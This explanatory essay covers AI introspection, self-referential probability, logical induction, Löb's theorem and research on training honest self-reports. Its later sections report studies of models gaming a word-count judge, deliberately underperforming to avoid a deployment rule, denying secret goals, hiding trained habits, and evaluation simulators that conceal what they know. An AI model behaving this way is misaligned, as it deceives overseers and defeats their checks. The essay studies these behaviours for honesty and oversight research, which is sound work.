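*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model's access to its internal state isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. The model must also represent that state as its own, rather than just react to it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, without understanding what had happened.

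The researchers tested four open models with an extra condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activity. The models often reported an alteration anyway, even though their instructions explained the difference, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. The researchers couldn't run this test on the version of Claude that Lindsey had used.

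Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on conflicting beliefs. Researchers had given models evidence against a fact the models had learned, such as evidence that Rome is the capital of France, and used internal activity to measure which belief was stronger. The models then had to predict which of three groups the measurement fell into. Llama 3 70B was right about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. But a simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well, though it probably had more examples to learn from. The model could therefore have done this well without inspecting its beliefs.

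In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This is stronger evidence because an outsider couldn't have guessed random weights from general knowledge about AI. But the models may have learned a fact about themselves during training and recalled it later, instead of observing how they made each choice.

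## When a system can hold true beliefs about its own behaviour

A tester might ask a system how likely it is to accept an even bet on rain, then offer the bet in the same conversation. Experiments with questionnaires suggest that a language model's description of itself can affect what it does next. Answering may therefore change how likely the system is to accept the bet, so even a system that knew everything about itself might have no correct answer to give.

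### Reports that affect what they describe

Let p be the system's stated probability that it will accept the bet, and let f(p) be the actual probability that it will accept after stating p. The report is correct only if f(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of f. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up to study any forecast that can influence its own outcome.

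Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the system accepts 20% of the time after saying 0 and 70% of the time after saying 1. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives 0.4, the only correct report. If the system says 0.7, the real probability is 0.55. If it corrects its report to 0.55, the real probability falls to 0.475. Each correction halves the distance to 0.4, so the system can approach the right answer without knowing the formula.

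Suppose a contrarian system predicts the probability that it will accept a bet, then accepts exactly when its prediction is below 0.5. If it predicts 0.49, it will certainly accept, and if it predicts 0.5, it will certainly refuse. Every possible prediction is therefore wrong by at least 0.5. But if the system decides by tossing a fair coin whenever it predicts exactly 0.5, that prediction is correct.

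The contrarian system without a coin has no solution because f jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals p. If f is continuous, a solution always exists. Since f(p) is a probability, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1. By continuity, it must equal 0 for some p in that range, and there f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to reports about more than two outcomes. Kakutani's theorem covers functions that jump, provided they can take any value in between at the jump. The contrarian system meets this condition if it can toss a coin with any bias.

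These theorems guarantee that a solution exists but don't show how to find it. If f(p) = 1 − p, the correct report is 0.5, but a system that starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting itself will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever.

There may also be several solutions. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, when readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money:

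f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. Repeated correction would move a prediction of 50% towards 10% and one of 70% towards 90%. The predictor can't use accuracy to choose between the three correct predictions, although the choice matters a great deal to the bank. The same problem arises for a system that will do whatever it says it is likely to do. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a predictor only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable.

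Rewarding accuracy may not lead a system to a fixed point, where its report matches its behaviour. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast has the best expected score if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But suppose the system accepts the bet with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p after reporting p. Its expected score is then 0.2 + 0.1p, and lower scores are better. The correct report of 0.4 scores 0.24, while a report of 0 scores 0.20, even though the system would then accept the bet 20% of the time. Reporting 0 makes the system's behaviour more predictable, which lowers the expected score by more than the error raises it.

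Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both correct and the report with the best expected score. If a report's influence is limited, they can design rules for two outcomes that bring the best-scoring report as close to a correct one as they like, but they prove that this is impossible for three or more outcomes. A system that ignores its own influence when choosing a report does better. If it reported 0.4, it would take the real probability to be 0.4 and have no reason to change its answer.

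### Machines that ask about themselves

A program that tries to predict itself by running a copy of itself may never finish, because the copy will run another copy, and so on. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by giving programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A program can ask it whether a machine M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if M consults the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

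- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability equals p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A machine could query an oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returns yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to return yes every time, which contradicts x being below 0.5. A value above 0.5 fails for the same reason. The oracle must therefore return yes with probability exactly 0.5, which makes the machine equivalent to the contrarian system with a coin. The machine can still determine its own probability to any precision by changing the threshold in its query. For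 example, the oracle returns yes for 0.49 and no for 0.51.

Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that one oracle can follow these rules for all such machines at once. They also build agents that use the oracle to choose the action with the higher expected utility. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, one of them would always want to switch. Agents that use the oracle each play heads half the time.

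In general, these agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Each equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the problem of choosing an oracle returns. For example, if two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, one oracle leads them to keep left and another leads them to keep right.

### Credences about one's own credences

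A system may also have beliefs about its beliefs. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "This sentence is not true". In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that such a language can nevertheless describe its own probabilities, almost exactly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where they developed it.)

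Let P be a coherent probability function over sentences, some of which are about P itself. An obvious requirement, which *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains, is that for all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

No coherent P can meet this requirement, because it leads to a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, then P must assign probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 1, so by the requirement P(G) is below 1.

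Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction: if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1. Under this rule, the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below 0.3" must have a probability of exactly 0.3. If its probability were 0.2, P would assign probability 1 to the claim that it is below 0.3. That claim is the sentence itself, so the sentence's probability would have to be 1, not 0.2. If its probability were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to the claim that it is above 0.3, so the sentence's probability would have to be 0. At exactly 0.3, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence's probability being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to its being below 0.3. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, compares this to a person who says their credence is almost exactly 30%, "maybe a little more, maybe a little less".

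The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, so it shows that a suitable P exists without showing how to compute one. P also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P can't even assign positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the principle. An ideal reasoner could therefore be right about each of its credences, to any finite precision, without being able to believe that it is always right about them.

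### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. Each day it assigns credences to sentences of a formal language, including sentences about its own credences, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. As in the tests for Dutch books, each credence is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. This condition is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, and a reasoner can satisfy it without knowing every logical truth. The algorithm sets each day's prices by searching for an approximate fixed point at which the traders can gain almost nothing.

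The theorem on introspection concerns a sequence of sentences, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, that a program can generate efficiently. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b by at least a small margin, the inductor's credence in "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" is close to 1.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside that range by at least a small margin, its credence in the same statement is close to 0.

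Both the margin and the error shrink towards zero as n increases. For example, if the inductor's credence in φₙ is 0.75 on a late enough day, it will be nearly certain that day that its credence is above 0.7. If its credence is exactly 0.7, the theorem guarantees nothing. It also doesn't guarantee accurate self-knowledge on any early day, because the inductor first has to learn how the sentences relate to its own prices.

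A logical inductor handles self-referential sentences in much the same way as P does. If each day's sentence is "Today's credence in this sentence is below 0.8", the inductor's credence approaches 0.8. When the price is clearly below 80 cents, traders can profit by buying, because the sentence will be true. When it is clearly above, they can profit by selling. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. Tiny price differences that traders can't predict have the same effect as a coin toss, though the algorithm doesn't toss one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to someone whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks, "Will your credence in this claim be below 80% at 10am tomorrow?" The person's credence should be so close to 80% that they can't tell what the scanner will show.

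### Coherence or accurate introspection

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie argued that sentences like these can make it rational to be incoherent. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) sets out the argument and discusses an example adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't fake it. She will therefore be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be is below 0.5.

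Suppose Alice knows this and is always certain what her credences are. If her credence in the promotion is at least 0.5, she is certain that she won't get it, so to be coherent her credence should be 0. If her credence is below 0.5, she is certain that she will get it, so her credence should be 1. She therefore has to give up either coherence or perfect introspection.

Caie argues for giving up coherence because incoherent credences can be more accurate. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 that she will get the promotion and 1 that she won't. She then won't get it, and her squared errors add up to 0.5² + 0² = 0.25. The best she can do with coherent credences is 0.5 and 0.5, for a total error of 0.5. This is compatible with Joyce's proof that some coherent credences would be closer to the truth whatever happens. Joyce compares credences while holding the facts fixed, whereas Caie considers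 the facts that would result from having each set of credences. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 are closer to the truth than Alice's whether or not she gets the promotion, but if she adopted them, her boss would promote her, and her total error would be 1.125.

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's standard because in some cases it requires an agent to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, or even to have negative credences. Its verdicts also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. She proposes instead that agents judge the accuracy of possible credences from the point of view of their present ones, and that they shouldn't bet according to their credences in such cases. Caie has since raised problems for the broader view that rational credences are those with the highest expected accuracy or other epistemic value. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, he argued in 2018 that in many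 cases this view makes all credences rational, makes none rational, or gives no verdict.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga suggested in 2005 that someone in Alice's position shouldn't believe that her credence and the outcome are linked in this way. Alice could doubt that her boss follows the rule. However, this reply doesn't work for the sentence "The probability of this sentence is not at least 0.5". The link between that sentence and its probability is provable in arithmetic, so an agent that is certain of arithmetic can't doubt it. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about such sentences.

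Another option is to give up perfect introspection. A logical inductor lacks it when its credence is too close to the threshold for it to determine which side the credence is on. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even people who are badly wrong about their own beliefs need not be open to a sure loss, so a Dutch book argument doesn't show that perfect introspection is required. Campbell-Moore would keep the idea behind introspection but restate it using a separate notion of truth, which avoids the contradiction.

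Giving up perfect introspection seems the least damaging of these options, since the error can be arbitrarily small and affects only credences at a threshold. The dispute matters to testers mainly when they choose questions. Any number a system gives in answer to "How likely are you to answer this question with a number below 50%?" will be wrong, so the question can't test how well the system knows itself.

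### What Löb's theorem forbids

Some systems might act only on what they can prove. Suppose such a system controls a valve and opens it only after proving that this is safe. It would like to approve tomorrow's decisions today, which requires a proof of "If I prove tomorrow that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of this kind can seldom prove such a statement about itself. If it includes basic arithmetic, then for any sentence A:

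If the system can prove "If A is provable, then A is true", it can prove A.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "If L is provable, then A is true". Suppose that the system can prove "If A is provable, then A is true". It can then reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable.
2. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of A.
3. If A is provable, then A is true.
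4. So if L is provable, A is true. This is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and A follows.

The valve system can therefore prove that it would be right about the valve only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It can check a proof once it has one, but it can't endorse all its future proofs in advance. If A is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

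A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes how logicians extend arithmetic with axioms stating that it is reliable. The new system can't prove its own reliability either. Yudkowsky and others worried that if an AI designing its successors accepted only those whose reasoning it could prove sound, each generation would have to use a weaker system of proof than the one before.

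Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove, but not how confident it can be. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor based on arithmetic comes to believe, with a credence approaching 1, that arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof shorter than a given length, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function. But its credence that arithmetic has no contradiction at all never approaches 1. The inductor also learns to trust its later judgment. Roughly, on the assumption that its future credence in a sentence will be above 0.95, its present credence in that sentence is at least about 0.95. The precise theorem makes an exception for self-referential sentences at the threshold, where the future credence may be wrong.

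### From ideal reasoners to language models

The examples with f(p) apply to any system whose reports affect its behaviour. A tester could estimate f for a language model by copying a conversation, inserting a different stated probability into each copy and counting how often the model then accepts the bet. With 100 trials for each probability, a measured rate near 40% would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A number the tester inserts might also affect the model differently from one the model produces itself.

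If the model reports only whole percentages, there may be no exactly correct report, even when f is continuous. But if changing the report never changes the real probability by more than the report itself changed, rounding the correct report makes it wrong by at most one percentage point. Sampling could also smooth out an abrupt switch like the contrarian system's, although Smolin and Wilder found that the decisions of the strongest models change near definite thresholds.

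The results on oracles and inductors assume much more. No computer could run a reflective oracle exactly, though *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses versions that a program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and has only poor bounds on how long its credences take to become accurate.

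Ordinary language model training has no equivalent of the traders, which profit whenever an inductor is wrong about itself in a way they can detect. The theorem on introspection therefore gives no reason to expect a model's beliefs about its own credences to be accurate. By analogy, it suggests that a model that has learned about itself should be least reliable about whether a credence or tendency is above or below a threshold when the true value is very close to that threshold. Löb's theorem doesn't directly restrict a model that relies on fallible judgment instead of proof. Such a model can say without contradiction that its reasoning is probably sound, but whether that claim is justified depends on how reliable its reasoning has been.

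## Bringing reports and behaviour into agreement

If a system reports a 70% chance of rain but refuses an even bet on it, its developer can make the two agree by training it either to report 40% or to accept the bet. The right choice depends on the cause of the mismatch. The developer should correct the report if the system is exaggerating a credence of 40%, and the decision if the system is failing to act on a well-supported credence of 70%. Sometimes the report and the decision draw on different information, as when a patient's chest pain affects whether a system orders a test but not the probability it states. The developer can then try to make the information available to both.

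The choice is harder when the report is about the system's own reasoning. Many AI agents check their work, and an agent may reach a conclusion and then judge it unjustified. Abandoning the conclusion can make the agent worse, even though it seems the obvious thing to do.

### When an agent rejects its own conclusion

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent that examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator can't point to an error, and this time the warning is wrong. The agent's self-assessment, the process that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. This makes the agent epistemically akratic, meaning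 that it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify it.

A developer could prevent this by having the system withdraw every conclusion its self-assessment rejects, a rule Agolli calls the veto. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is right because they disagree about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of one's reasoning rather than about the question itself.

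On one view, the warning defeats the justification that the source code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion. The best argument for this view is that if the agent could rationally keep both beliefs, it could combine them and infer that its evidence happens to be misleading in this case. It could then dismiss every warning about its reliability by appealing to the conclusions that the warnings call into question.

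Michael Titelbaum agrees that akrasia is always irrational but thinks a mistaken belief about what rationality requires is never rational. So on his view, when a warning is misleading, the system should revise its self-assessment rather than its conclusion. Others, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think the source code can justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the self-assessment.

The veto also has a practical defence that doesn't depend on who is right. If most warnings are accurate and the agent can't tell which ones aren't, it will do better by obeying them all than by ignoring them all. Lasonen-Aarnio makes much the same argument about people. Someone who obeyed only the accurate warnings would do better still, but that would require responding to mistakes they hadn't noticed, which she thinks people normally can't do.

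### Information the self-assessment can't use

Agolli argues that an AI agent might be sensitive to such mistakes. A system may or may not use information that someone could recover from its internal activity when it decides which conclusions to keep, and that information may or may not be available to its self-assessment. For example, Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues, who compared how well a probe of a model's internal activity and the model's own judgment separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The probe scored 0.85 and the model scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, predicted whether it would change an answer after contrary advice.

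Agolli calls an agent dissociated if a signal about the soundness of its reasoning affects which conclusions it keeps, but its self-assessment has access to neither that signal nor the agent's record of keeping sound conclusions. In an access table, the signal would be in the row for keeping a conclusion but not in the row for assessing one. Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown any current system to be dissociated. Existing studies measure whether answers are correct, and bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer.

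Agolli supposes that an agent has received warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, 100 reached by sound reasoning and 900 by defective reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping a defective one scores −1, and giving up a conclusion scores 0. Obeying every warning scores 0, and ignoring every warning scores −800, so the veto is the right policy for an agent with no other information.

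Now suppose the agent has a signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones, for a score of 50. Its self-assessment can't use the signal but has other evidence, such as a fallible check of the disputed step:

| Signal | Check | Sound | Defective | Agent's response | Self-assessment |
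|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 | Keeps the conclusion | Approves |
| Present | Not passed | 57 | 44 | Keeps the conclusion | Rejects |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 | Gives it up | Approves |
| Absent | Not passed | 3 | 836 | Gives it up | Rejects |

The self-assessment approves the 60 conclusions that pass the check, because 40 of them are sound, and rejects the other 940, because only 60 of them are. It is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. Imposing the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37.

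A generally reliable self-assessment can still be a poor guide when it conflicts with the agent's behaviour. Most conclusions the agent keeps rest on sound reasoning, so those it keeps despite a negative self-assessment include many that the self-assessment judged wrongly. Most of the 920 correct verdicts are about conclusions that the agent had given up anyway.

A rejection is still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 approved ones. Suppose the agent can report its conclusions to other investigators, with the same scores for sound and defective reports, and can first check whether a conclusion is sound, which deducts 0.2 from its score. Checking a rejected conclusion raises the expected score for reporting it from about 0.13 to 0.36, while checking an approved one lowers it from 0.95 to 0.77. The agent does best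 if it keeps all 140 conclusions and checks only the rejected ones before reporting them.

These results depend heavily on the numbers. If the signal were present in 90% of the sound cases and 10% of the defective ones, the agent would keep 90 of each and score 0, no better than if it obeyed every warning. If the agent lost 2 points instead of 1 for keeping a defective conclusion, and the self-assessment's verdicts stayed the same, the veto would raise the score from 5 to 36. So a veto may be sensible where mistakes are serious, but Agolli's argument shows that a developer can't justify it by the self-assessment's overall accuracy.

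### Why rewarding agreement can backfire

A developer could drop the veto and reward the agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that the same conflict can require opposite corrections. In another example, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent rightly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment, so this time it should abandon the conclusion.

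Agolli illustrates the point with two imaginary groups of 1,000 warned cases, each with 100 sound conclusions. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and the self-assessment rejects everything. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 95 are sound in the first group and 45 in the second. The veto lowers the score from 50 to 0 in the first group and raises it from −50 to 0 in the second. The opposite rule, which Agolli calls the echo, makes the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps. This raises the number of correct self-assessments from 900 to 950 in the first group and lowers it from 900 to 850 in the second. Because the pattern of conflict is the same in both groups, no rule based only on that pattern can distinguish them.

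Training for agreement could therefore teach an agent to abandon good conclusions, or to approve everything in its self-assessment. Agolli cites two studies that found similar failures, though neither rewarded agreement as such. In one, models prompted to review their answers without outside feedback made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. In the other, models' own grades determined their training rewards, and the grades rose but accuracy didn't. Conflict can also increase because an agent has improved, for example when its self-assessment starts to detect errors it used to miss.

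Agolli proposes a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. The self-assessment should be able to force withdrawal only if evidence shows that this helps the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that guides what the agent keeps should also be able to correct the self-assessment, which needs independent checks so that it doesn't just repeat the agent's decisions about what to keep. Even when the agent keeps a conclusion, the rejection may be a good reason to mark it as contested or to delay an irreversible action.

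In the example, giving the self-assessment access to the signal would end the conflict and keep the 57 sound conclusions. Someone who thinks that warnings defeat justification could accept this repair, because the agent would no longer believe anything against its own judgment. The repair also avoids the circular reasoning they object to, if researchers have shown that the signal is reliable by comparing it with the facts.

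### Training models to describe their choices

This repair requires a model that can learn to report what drives its decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional decision-makers, each assigned random weights for the features of their options. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the weights. In separate contexts, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The models' answers correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before this training, when the models could only guess, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

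The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest figure researchers have found for people, about 0.80. The correlations also rose for new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what a character would like could guide both the choices and the reports.

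The reports came to track behaviour, but the two could still have separate causes. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might recall stored facts about itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared cause inside Qwen3 32B, which they trained only on choices. Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83 respectively.

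Atkinson and colleagues used these two versions to build 32 pairs of models, training both members of each pair on the same new character. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contribution for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are the same. When they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the models with accurate reports also recovered more of their performance on the other task.

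This is good evidence that an accurate report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the measure can't reliably classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

### Training models to admit faults

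A model may also hide accurate information about itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They tested it on much longer tasks in which the system prompt contained a goal and instructions to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book flights only on American Airlines, although those flights cost far more.

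When the researchers asked directly, the original model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means admitting every hidden goal and never inventing one. Further questions recovered 28 to 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training changed only the reports, and the model still pursued its hidden goals about as successfully as before. It admitted to the goals in its instructions whether or not it had carried them out. Because those instructions were in its context, the model only had to be willing to disclose them, so the results may not extend to goals acquired in training.

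A further experiment suggests that the training worked by linking reports to beliefs. Li and colleagues used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to say, correctly, that its answers were wrong mostly removed the effect on hidden goals, while training it to endorse those answers, which it believed, preserved much of the effect. The original training also made the model less likely to follow system instructions when they conflicted with user instructions, from 72% of the time to 61%.

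OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a confession after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it did. Another model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model broke no instructions, so if it had broken instructions in 22% of cases, it would have left one violation in five unconfessed.

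In another experiment, the model in training had to write sentences of set lengths, but the model judging it was bad at counting words. The model in training learned to cheat by adding false word counts. Its answers got worse, but its confessions improved until it admitted nearly every failure. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) think this happened because telling the truth was the easiest way to earn the reward. Even a weak judge can confirm that a word count is false once the model points it out.

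Confessions can still leave out the reason for a fault. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues also haven't tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, so it is unclear how much a confession draws on the model's internal activity and how much on rereading the answer.

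Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to reveal habits that models had learned in training. They trained known habits into hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models, each trained to hide a worrying habit. An investigating agent identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

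However, the adapter often made models describe habits they didn't have. Models that deliberately underperformed said so in 33.0% of their responses, but models with other hidden habits made the same claim in 15.8% of theirs, so some of the reports only sounded like self-knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses an adapter for a different purpose. Developers switch it off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the honest reporter can't change the behaviour the reporter describes.

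### What feedback can't guarantee

Developers can reward honest reports only where they can judge them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study questions where developers can't do this. In one example, a weather system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. Sunshine is latent, meaning the developers can't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

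Friedl and colleagues represent such situations with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect one another, what the system observes before it answers, and what determines its reward. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every possible value ŷ:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations)

Here P is the probability the system itself assigns. If it assigns sunshine a probability of 0.7, the honest answer is "sunny". The definition covers plain answers like this one, not stated probabilities.

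During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An honest system can earn this reward, but so can an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the evaluator will believe. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would think, and would earn full reward either way. The two policies would give different answers only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

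The impossibility theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some in others.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof shows that both are optimal in every training situation, so a training method that favours neither could produce either. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions every system that performs optimally is dishonest.

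The main theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't make dishonesty likely. It depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, and real training may well favour one kind of system. Barak and colleagues' claim that honesty is the easiest policy implies that training favours honest systems, and Li and colleagues' results show honest reporting spreading well beyond the training examples. Neither guarantees honesty on questions that no judge can check. For example, a judge that can't detect subtle cheating might give full reward to a confession that mentions only minor faults.

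Developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion with an evaluator that never makes mistakes, even outside training, or with a training method that isn't indifferent, such as one that uses evidence from a network's internal activity to favour honest systems. Correcting some of the evaluator's mistakes would reduce the risk, but the theorem still applies while any remain. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, honesty would be harder even to define.

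A system's behaviour can help reveal that it is an evaluation simulator. A drone might report a clear path because its operator would think the path was clear, yet steer around an obstacle that only the drone has detected. An observer could notice this mismatch without knowing whether the obstacle is there. But if developers trained the drone to avoid such mismatches, the check would become part of its training feedback, and the drone might learn to fly into the obstacle or hide its detour.

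### Testing a repair

Before changing a system, a developer should choose a standard that depends on neither its reports nor its decisions, and measure both against it. For forecasts of rain, the standard could be the recorded weather. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and refuses an even $10 bet on rain each time. The table gives the Brier score, for which lower is better, and the total winnings:

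| Policy | Brier score if 70 days are wet | Winnings if 70 days are wet | Brier score if 40 days are wet | Winnings if 40 days are wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair: report 70%, refuse | 0.21 | $0 | 0.33 | $0 |
| Change the report: report 40%, refuse | 0.30 | $0 | 0.24 | $0 |
| Change the decision: report 70%, accept | 0.21 | $400 | 0.33 | −$200 |

Either repair makes the report and the decision agree, but if 70 days are wet, only changing the decision helps, and if 40 are wet, only changing the report does. For an agent that checks its own reasoning, the developer should count how often each side is right when they disagree, as in Agolli's 57 and 44. The test cases should include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning, so that the count measures soundness as well as correctness.

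After the repair, the developer should repeat the measurements on cases not used in training. For example, a system trained on bets could be tested on deciding when to water fields. Some cases should be ones where the trainers' feedback would have been wrong but the truth later became known, because an evaluation simulator would fail on them. Agolli recommends comparing the repaired system with a copy trained similarly but without any reward for agreement, and also suggests asking about errors in more than one way, since a model may learn to report approval while still being able to find the mistake. If agreement has increased but neither the reports nor the decisions have improved against the standard, the developer should undo the repair.
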